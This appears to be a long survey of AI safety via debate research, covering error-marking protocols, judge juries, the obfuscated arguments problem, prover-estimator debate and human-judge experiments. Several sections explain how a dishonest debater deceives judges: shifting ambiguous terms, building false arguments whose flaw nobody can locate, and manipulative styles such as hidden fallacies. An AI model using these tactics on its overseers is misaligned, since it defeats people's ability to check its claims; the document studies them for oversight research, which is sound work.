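Geoffrey Irving described a partial remedy in a 2025 post for UK AISI. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that developers do not know which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with his own.

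Bob can use this power to correct the judge. If Alice's false claim survives only because of human mistakes, he marks those mistakes and supplies the right answers. But he can also mark correct answers and replace them with false ones. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would survive any changes Bob is allowed to make.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible small questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can change ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he changes it and wins, even if she is right. If she needs a majority of 25 answers and all 25 support her, he would have to change 13, so she wins. If ε were 1%, Bob could change 100 answers, including all 25. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai raised the concern that the questions that bear on any one dispute may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob can change every one of them.

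Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. This is the same regress, applied to ε. Irving suggested that developers could compare ordinary judgments with those of larger teams with more expertise and time, which are more accurate on some questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the system can tolerate, but people's real error rate might be higher.

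"Share of questions" is also ambiguous. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but about nearly all of the strange questions that trained debaters bring them. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that debaters raise. They can observe those questions, but they would still be assuming that people answer them well.

In practice, a list of every question Bob would mark is also far too long to write down. Irving's solution is a form of cross-examination that puts each question separately to a copy of Bob saved at the start. Random samples would show whether the copy marks too many questions. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

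### Juries

Voudouris proposes having several people judge each debate. If their blind spots differ, a debater has to find a question that fools most of them. Suppose each of five judges is wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions, a single judge would be wrong on 1,000, but a majority of the five would be wrong on only about 86.

A debater who can search well enough may still find those 86, so even a jury whose members make unrelated errors only makes judge hacking harder and doesn't rule it out. If the jurors share a bias, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong about a question, the majority of a 15-person jury will be wrong 79% of the time.

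*SLMJury* (2026), which tests panels of AI judges, gives a formula for how much voting can reduce the variance of a panel's error:

V = (1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, e is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), nine judges reduce the variance to 11% of a single judge's. They reduce it only to 73% if ρ is 0.7, and to 96% if ρ is 0.95.

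These correlations are realistic for AI judges. On one dataset, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated them at 0.66 to 0.71 for juries from one model family and 0.94 to 0.97 for juries from another. Juries that mixed families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. People may differ from one another more usefully than models do. Early experiments found that voting helped human judges more than AI judges.

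### Questions with no agreed answer

The replies to the sceptic all depend on there being a right answer for the judge to find. UK AISI states this assumption in its research agenda, where it supposes that a model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

Many of the questions people most want help with are partly about values. In a dispute over two immigration policies, for example, some of the disagreement is factual, such as how each policy would affect wages. A debate could reduce that part to claims a judge can check. But two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much the interests of would-be immigrants should count compared with those of current residents. A debate could narrow the dispute to this question, which is short enough to state in one sentence but no easier to answer than the original.

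An opponent can still help, perhaps a lot, by exposing a false premise or showing that a debater's principle leads to conclusions the judge rejects. But once both positions are consistent and well informed, the opponent has no error left to expose. Developers also cannot say whether the judge has ranked the two positions correctly, or test the judge on similar questions with known answers. A larger jury measures its members' views more precisely, but the result still depends on who they are. Choosing them means deciding whose values should shape the model, which a developer writing a reward by hand would also have had to decide. On these questions, the sceptic's conclusion is close to correct.

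One solution is to define the right answer as the one people would give after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Convincing the judge would then be the goal, provided that the judge hears the right arguments and responds to them in the right way. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show why that condition matters, since the methods that changed people's political opinions most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Removing the false claims would not be enough, because a debater can also mislead by choosing which true facts to reveal, as in feature debate. Developers would need a rule for telling fair persuasion from manipulation, and people who disagree about the policy may disagree about that rule too.

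## Can a false argument win by being too complex to check?

When Alice gave a wrong total for 1,024 numbers, Bob could add up the numbers himself to find which half contained the error. On harder questions, he may have no way to locate the error. In experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

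### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half of this work. People stood in for very capable models as the debaters. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems that need little mathematics. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts while floating in water. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted rules that gave honesty a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that.

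Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each debater made an argument of two to four claims and objected to parts of the other's. One disputed objection then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

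Under these rules, dishonest debaters began using ambiguous terms. One argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water need not spill over, because the air no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater answered each objection by switching to the meaning it didn't refute.

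The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. Bob asks a copy of the dishonest debater, saved earlier in the debate, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it doesn't, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it does, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the players replayed the debate from the earlier round.

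Cross-examination works against a debater who changes the story, but not against one who commits to every detail of a long argument and sincerely doesn't know which detail is false, because that debater can answer every question consistently. Beth Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther, and as the honest debater she couldn't find the flaw in that argument.

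### One false step in a hundred

A later write-up by Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update* (2020), gives a recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two statements is false. Because F is false, the first statement is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Bob knows F is false, so he knows Alice has made a mistake, but he can't say which statement is wrong unless he can find out whether A is true. Alice can split both statements again in a similar way to get four, still with exactly one false, and seven rounds of splitting produce 128. In a physics debate, she would pick statements that sound like what an honest debater would say.

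Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps. Its conclusion holds only if every step is true, and one step is false. If Bob doesn't know which step is false and can challenge only one, he has a 1% chance of choosing it. Otherwise the judge examines a true step and sides with Alice. Bob could honestly say that each step is 99% likely to be true and that the conclusion is still false, but this gives the judge nothing to check.

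The judge could decide to distrust any argument like this. But suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob is the one lying. He can also say that one of the steps must be wrong and that he doesn't know which. Consider a judge who begins by thinking the two situations equally likely and then checks steps at random, finding them all true:

| Steps checked, all true | Probability that the argument is sound |
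|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |

The judge has to check nearly everything to tell a long, correct argument from one with a hidden flaw, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary. If the judge accepts arguments when the opponent can't find a flaw, obfuscated arguments can win, but rejecting them makes honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

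Honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Barnes and Christiano show two that were less than half written out and already contained around 30 statements. In these two, the largest disagreement over any final statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

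Bob may be able to explain why an argument deserves suspicion even when he can't find its flaw. A quick mathematical test can show that a number hundreds of digits long has factors without revealing what they are. If Alice claims that the number has no factor below some point and none above it, Bob knows that one claim is false but not which. He can still tell the judge that finding factors is extremely hard, so his failure to find one means little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would defeat debate. In physics, however, Bob may be suspicious only because he has solved many similar problems and this approach feels wrong. An expert can be justified in trusting that feeling even if they can't turn it into an argument that a layperson could check.

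The 2020 evidence shows that a false argument can be too complex to check, but not how common such arguments would be. Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were less sure that these arguments would help a dishonest debater in unstructured debates, where many easier tricks are available. Barnes wrote in 2025 that their method of constructing the arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters might have done better with independent lines of evidence instead of long chains of reasoning. Geoffrey Irving replied that most experiments since the 2020 work had been too small in various ways to detect the problem.

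### Can Alice prove that her steps are checkable?

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. That works only if the argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may have learned shortcuts during training that let it solve a problem quickly, while an argument that people could follow might be far too long to produce.

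The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems like the ones in her argument. If she claims that a huge number has no factors in some range, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her about the product, whose factors he already knows. If she can't solve it, the judge has reason to doubt her original claim. It is difficult to find such test problems for other subjects, and the post describes cases where the approach works and others where it fails.

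### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different solution. It is the game described earlier in which Alice bets against Bob's probabilities, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw himself. In the current version of the protocol, from July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that it is. Alice receives a small payment that is larger, on average, when Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
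2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
4. A fixed rule calculates what Bob's new figures imply about the claim. If they differ from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, he pays her in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she pays him.
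5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgment of the remaining claim replaces Bob's new figures, and the final bet depends on that.

In this version of debate, Alice chooses which part of the argument to examine next, whereas Bob chose in the original. The stakes also rise each round, so Bob can later lose more from an early lie than he gained from it.

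Suppose Alice's argument has one false step in 100 and, for simplicity, that she makes all 100 steps subclaims at once. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives every step a probability of 99%. These figures also imply that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't win anything in step 4.

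She then picks a step and bets on it. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so 99% is the right figure as far as she can tell. Betting against a right figure gains her nothing on average, as in the earlier example with 90%, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of steps because separate probabilities for each step are not enough. If he gave each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 37%. That contradicts his estimate of 0 for the conclusion, and Alice could collect on the difference.

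This result depends on Alice not knowing which step is false. If she knew and Bob did not, she could pick the false step, bet that 99% was too high, and collect 0.99 after defending a false conclusion. Replying to a question about this under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said the protocol needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. Using copies of one model for both roles should help provide that guarantee. The protection fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

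### What the theorem says

The theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares what Alice earns by telling the truth with what she earns otherwise. Let d be the number of times she splits a claim, and let ρ measure how fragile her arguments are. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, then whatever Bob does,

Alice's average reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

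For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is also a Bob with limited computing power who can hold her to

Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob computes more. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an Alice who always tells the truth earns at least 1/256. One who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/256 plus η, so honesty pays better if η is small enough. It follows that if Alice settles on the strategy that pays best when Bob responds as well as he can, she will answer nearly every question correctly, provided that nearly all of them meet the conditions.

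An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its subclaims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the earlier example of 99 papers, if 66 support the claim, ρ is about 4, because at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

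The 100-step argument violates this condition badly. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the argument is sound, the payments are set for ρ = 4, and Bob lies. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99%, as the honest Bob did when the argument was false. His figures are consistent, so Alice can't collect anything until the final bet, where she earns only 0.01 by showing that a true step should have been given 100% instead of 99%. If Bob had told the truth, he would have paid her 1/16, or about 0.06, so lying saves him money.

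Fragile arguments therefore lose even when they are sound. Barnes pointed this out in 2025, writing that the protocol does not solve the examples from the physics debates. She noted that the requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must hold. But Alice needs to find only one stable argument, and the payments encourage her to look for one.

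No one yet knows how often stable arguments exist for the questions people care about. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under the definition of stability in the 2025 version of their paper, a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it, but they did not know how well a judge could tell whether pieces of evidence were independent. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in that version's main theorem and corrected the definition. For mathematical claims, where one wrong step usually invalidates the argument, the corrected paper suggests having debaters supply proofs that a computer can check and using the estimator for less exact evidence.

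Li and colleagues, including those three researchers, have since shown that better rules alone would not remove the restriction. In their protocol, if Alice's argument isn't too fragile, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from how much each one matters. Honesty is then the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does, while the 2025 protocol offers its protection only on average. But Bob may need to repeat the debate about ρᵈ times to catch a lie, where d is the number of levels. With three levels of 99 papers each and ρ = 4, that is on the order of 64 debates, whereas an exhaustive search would mean checking about 970,000 final claims. If a single error can overturn each level, this advantage disappears. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and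 receiving answers. Going further would require knowing something about how people arrive at their answers.

The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. The computation he needs grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims that factor is already about a billion, so real splits would need far fewer than 100. The proof constructs his strategy using a procedure that needs the right answers, which nobody could run in practice, so a training algorithm would have to find the strategy some other way.

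### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do this with language models in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. Their prover and estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model by 2026 standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked the final claims several times, and a majority vote decided the result.

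Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was trained in every iteration to match the stronger models' verdicts on subclaims. Its penalty was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the verdict, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. Updating the estimator more often follows the theory, which assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy before the prover changes it.

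Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from the original model's. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters had the same problems, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

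Guan and Hou conclude that reinforcement learning did not produce the incentives that the theory assumes. They attribute this to failures that reinforced one another. Incoherent subclaims made the verdicts noisy, which made the estimator hard to train, and the erratic estimator gave the prover no clear signal about what would be rewarded. They call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, and regard it as a structural problem that scale alone does not explain.

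Guan and Hou's data show only that these rewards did not teach small models to split up claims sensibly within a short training run. They don't show how a model that had responded to the rewards would behave. In 100 iterations, the prover received only about 20 updates, under a penalty for straying from the original model. A prover that changed so little can't have learned much of the behavior described in the paper's abstract, where agents settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving uninformative arguments. Guan and Hou say that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved much the same.

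This result doesn't count against the theorem either, and Guan and Hou say that it shouldn't be read as a refutation. The theorem describes what happens if Alice can answer every subclaim, her arguments are stable, and both sides play close to their best. A model that can't write a relevant subclaim doesn't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The estimator's results are more troubling in practice, because it didn't learn to give useful probabilities even with an answer key for the subclaims, which developers would lack on the tasks debate is meant for. Larger models may well do better, but the tested range of one to eight billion parameters is too narrow to show by how much.

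The experiment also did not test obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend starting with final claims that a program can check, training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then introducing deep arguments with hidden flaws. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch for debate, has suggested a test of whether stable arguments are available. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether that proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau is unsure what would count as independent evidence for such a claim.

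## How well do people judge debates?

Two experiments in 2022 found that debate did not help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long passage to write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it, and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by some of the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

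A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with questions from the same collection, QuALITY. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge could trust their wording. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, then continue or end the debate. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team.

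Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. If the opponent made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. Debates also averaged fewer rounds (2.7 versus 4.0), and the judge saw only 3.5% of the story. Some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, so the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would have scored about 92.5%.

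Participants competed for a place on a leaderboard, and the judge's score for each session was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% immediately scores −1. After continuing twice, a judge who gives the right answer 90% scores −0.25, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.42. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. After a consultancy, judges were right three times out of four, but their confident mistakes and extra rounds cost them so much that they would have scored higher by saying 50% at the start.

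Most of the judge's mistakes came from consultancies with dishonest consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that as debaters become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. Their data fit this idea, but they cover only two levels of skill, and people differ from GPT-4 in many other ways.

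### What changed between 2022 and 2023?

The judges in 2022 could read the passage for 90 seconds. They may have learned as much from skimming it as from the arguments, which were written by people they had reason to distrust. In 2023, judges depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story. They could also ask questions, and a debater who lied risked having to defend the lie because the debate could always go on for another round.

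The two groups also used different baselines. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments add anything to what people can find out alone, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two unreliable advisers are better than one. A judge who has seen no part of a story can only guess between two answers, so almost any information helps, and both debate and consultancy did far better than guessing. The 2023 result therefore applies to cases where the judge can't examine the material, and it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Debate was designed for such cases, although a hidden story is an easier obstacle than an argument the judge can't follow.

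### Judges who already have an opinion

Another advantage of fictional stories is that judges usually have no prior opinion about the answers. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people online as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Each judge first said whether a factual claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The judge then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds and answered again. All the models had access to reference sources.

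Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The accuracy after debate is well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 for people judging debates on reading comprehension, but the judges in this study had beliefs to overcome and could not rely on highlighted quotes from a single text.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports clearer evidence that debate helps judges keep right answers than that it helps them correct wrong ones. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued against it, but much less often after a debate. Among judges who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, 33% corrected it after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference small enough to be chance.

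In the largest study of this kind, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and "mirror" molecules. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

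Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

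The table shows both studies' results by what the judges believed at the start.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
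| Carro and colleagues: wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In the COVID-19 study, sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so a person's general views barely predicted whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. Consultancy seemed to harm people with mainstream views and help sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2026 study, the general belief mattered a great deal. Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong belief, though they were still right less than half the time after the debate.

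There is stronger evidence that debates improved judges' accuracy than that the 57.6% they reached was better than chance. With 92 people, that figure is too close to 50% to rule out luck. Chance could also easily explain the nine-point lead over consultancy in groups this small. Two other groups in the study read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Pooling all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate gives a rise from 48% to 59%. This is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the 16-point rise in the main condition, where people happened to start unusually low.

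Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Votes, discussions and AI juries

In theory, juries help because different people have different blind spots. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When votes counted equally, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

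Most of this improvement came from the debate, since the same groups voted before and after it. If three people each have an independent 59% chance of being right, their majority will be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly how often the equally weighted votes were right. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the verdict to the right answer in only two more groups.

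In another experiment, discussing a debate did not improve people's accuracy. They read the debate, gave their answers, and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points.

AI judges responded to debate less consistently than people did. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models were still right far more often than people, probably because they had seen the facts in training, so debate could add little.

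To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold the right or the wrong general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one, whereas people with the wrong belief improved by 24 points. But the researchers had told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it may have been following the first instruction instead of weighing the arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same wrong beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

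Rahman and colleagues found the opposite, that models judged debates better than people did. They gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that people judge debates better than models do. Which group judges better seems to depend on what the model already knows and how strongly its instructions tie it to a belief.

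Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss the debate in panels of three or seven. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority. A lone dissenter with the right answer also gave it up more often than a lone dissenter with the wrong answer adopted the right one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). If this pattern is real, discussion among identical judges favours wrong answers over right answers that start with the same number of supporters.

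The evidence for that asymmetry is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant in tests on three-judge panels. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The finding also applies only to AI panels. When people discussed a debate, about as many switched to the wrong answer as to the right one.

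### When one side argues manipulatively

In the experiments described so far, both debaters worked under the same rules. Liu and colleagues gave one side an extra instruction to use a manipulative style, which produced the 8.6-point shift mentioned earlier. They started with four detective stories and wrote one ordinary debate for each. They then made 64 altered versions, in which one side used one of four styles:

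- *anchoring*, which keeps returning to the facts that the debater presented first;
- *jargon*, which uses technical or legal language to sound authoritative;
- *verbosity*, which adds words and detail without changing the overall argument;
- *fallacy*, which relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as treating two options as the only ones.

Participants earned a $0.50 bonus for picking the real culprit. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it used a manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did. The average advantage of using a manipulative style is half that gap, about 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The styles appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the advantage went to the manipulative side regardless of who was right.

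The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because only about 75 people saw each style. Developers therefore can't use the study to determine which style to worry about most, or whether every style works.

In the ordinary debates, the side that spoke first won 70.8% of verdicts, slightly more than when it used a manipulative style. Compared with this baseline, the styles helped only the second speaker. The difference could be noise, since only 72 people read ordinary debates, but it means the evidence for the 8.6-point shift comes mostly from comparing one manipulated debate with another.

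Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and regenerated the rest, so randomly chosen jargon would probably have less effect. But training would apply a similar selection, since it keeps whatever succeeds with the judge.

Before those six judges saw a debate, another AI judge had scored both sides out of 30 for clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Each side needed at least 27, which counts as "excellent" on the rubric. Speeches built around a deliberate fallacy still passed, so a developer could not rely on this kind of rubric to filter them out.

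Participants found the culprit only about 52% of the time overall, and 51% in the ordinary debates. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Researchers would need to run the same stories in both orders to separate these explanations.

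### Can both results from October 2026 be right?

Carro's group found that people became more accurate after reading a debate, and Liu's group found that manipulative styles of argument changed people's verdicts. These findings are compatible because Liu's group tested the effect of changing how one side argued, not the effect of reading a debate. Liu's group did not ask participants for a verdict before the debate or compare debate with consultancy, so their study doesn't show whether debate helped.

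A rough calculation shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose the right answer wins 58% of debates when both sides argue in the same way, and a manipulative style raises a side's win rate by nine percentage points. The right answer would then win 67% of the time if only the honest side used that style, but 49% if only the dishonest side did, which would eliminate the benefit of debate. These figures come from different tasks, so they illustrate the relative size of the effects and do not predict the outcome of any particular debate.

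In self-play, both sides can learn a style that works. Verbosity and jargon help both sides equally, so their effects might largely cancel out. But a well-hidden fallacy is more useful to a debater who has no sound argument. Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a manipulative style in the same debate, so their results don't measure how much the effects would cancel.

The tasks also differed in what an honest debater could contribute. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, a debater could tell the judge that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that supersonic flight never worked. In the detective debates, both sides argued about what the same facts meant. Michael and colleagues' debaters could quote a hidden story, and those in the COVID-19 study could cite sources. Debate may help people most when the honest side can produce a decisive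 fact.

Some of the explanations participants gave for their verdicts in the detective study fit this idea. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Neither comparison shows that directing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate.

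### Would trained judges do better?

Most of the recent evidence comes from crowd workers, who are paid small amounts for short online tasks. Developers could choose their judges more carefully, train them, and tell them how they did after each practice debate. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study came closest to this. Many were experienced debaters, and all the judges learned the right answer after every session. Each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of their human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 they judged between them. Picking out the best judges afterwards exaggerates their skill, since some will have been lucky, but the results suggest that selecting judges could help.

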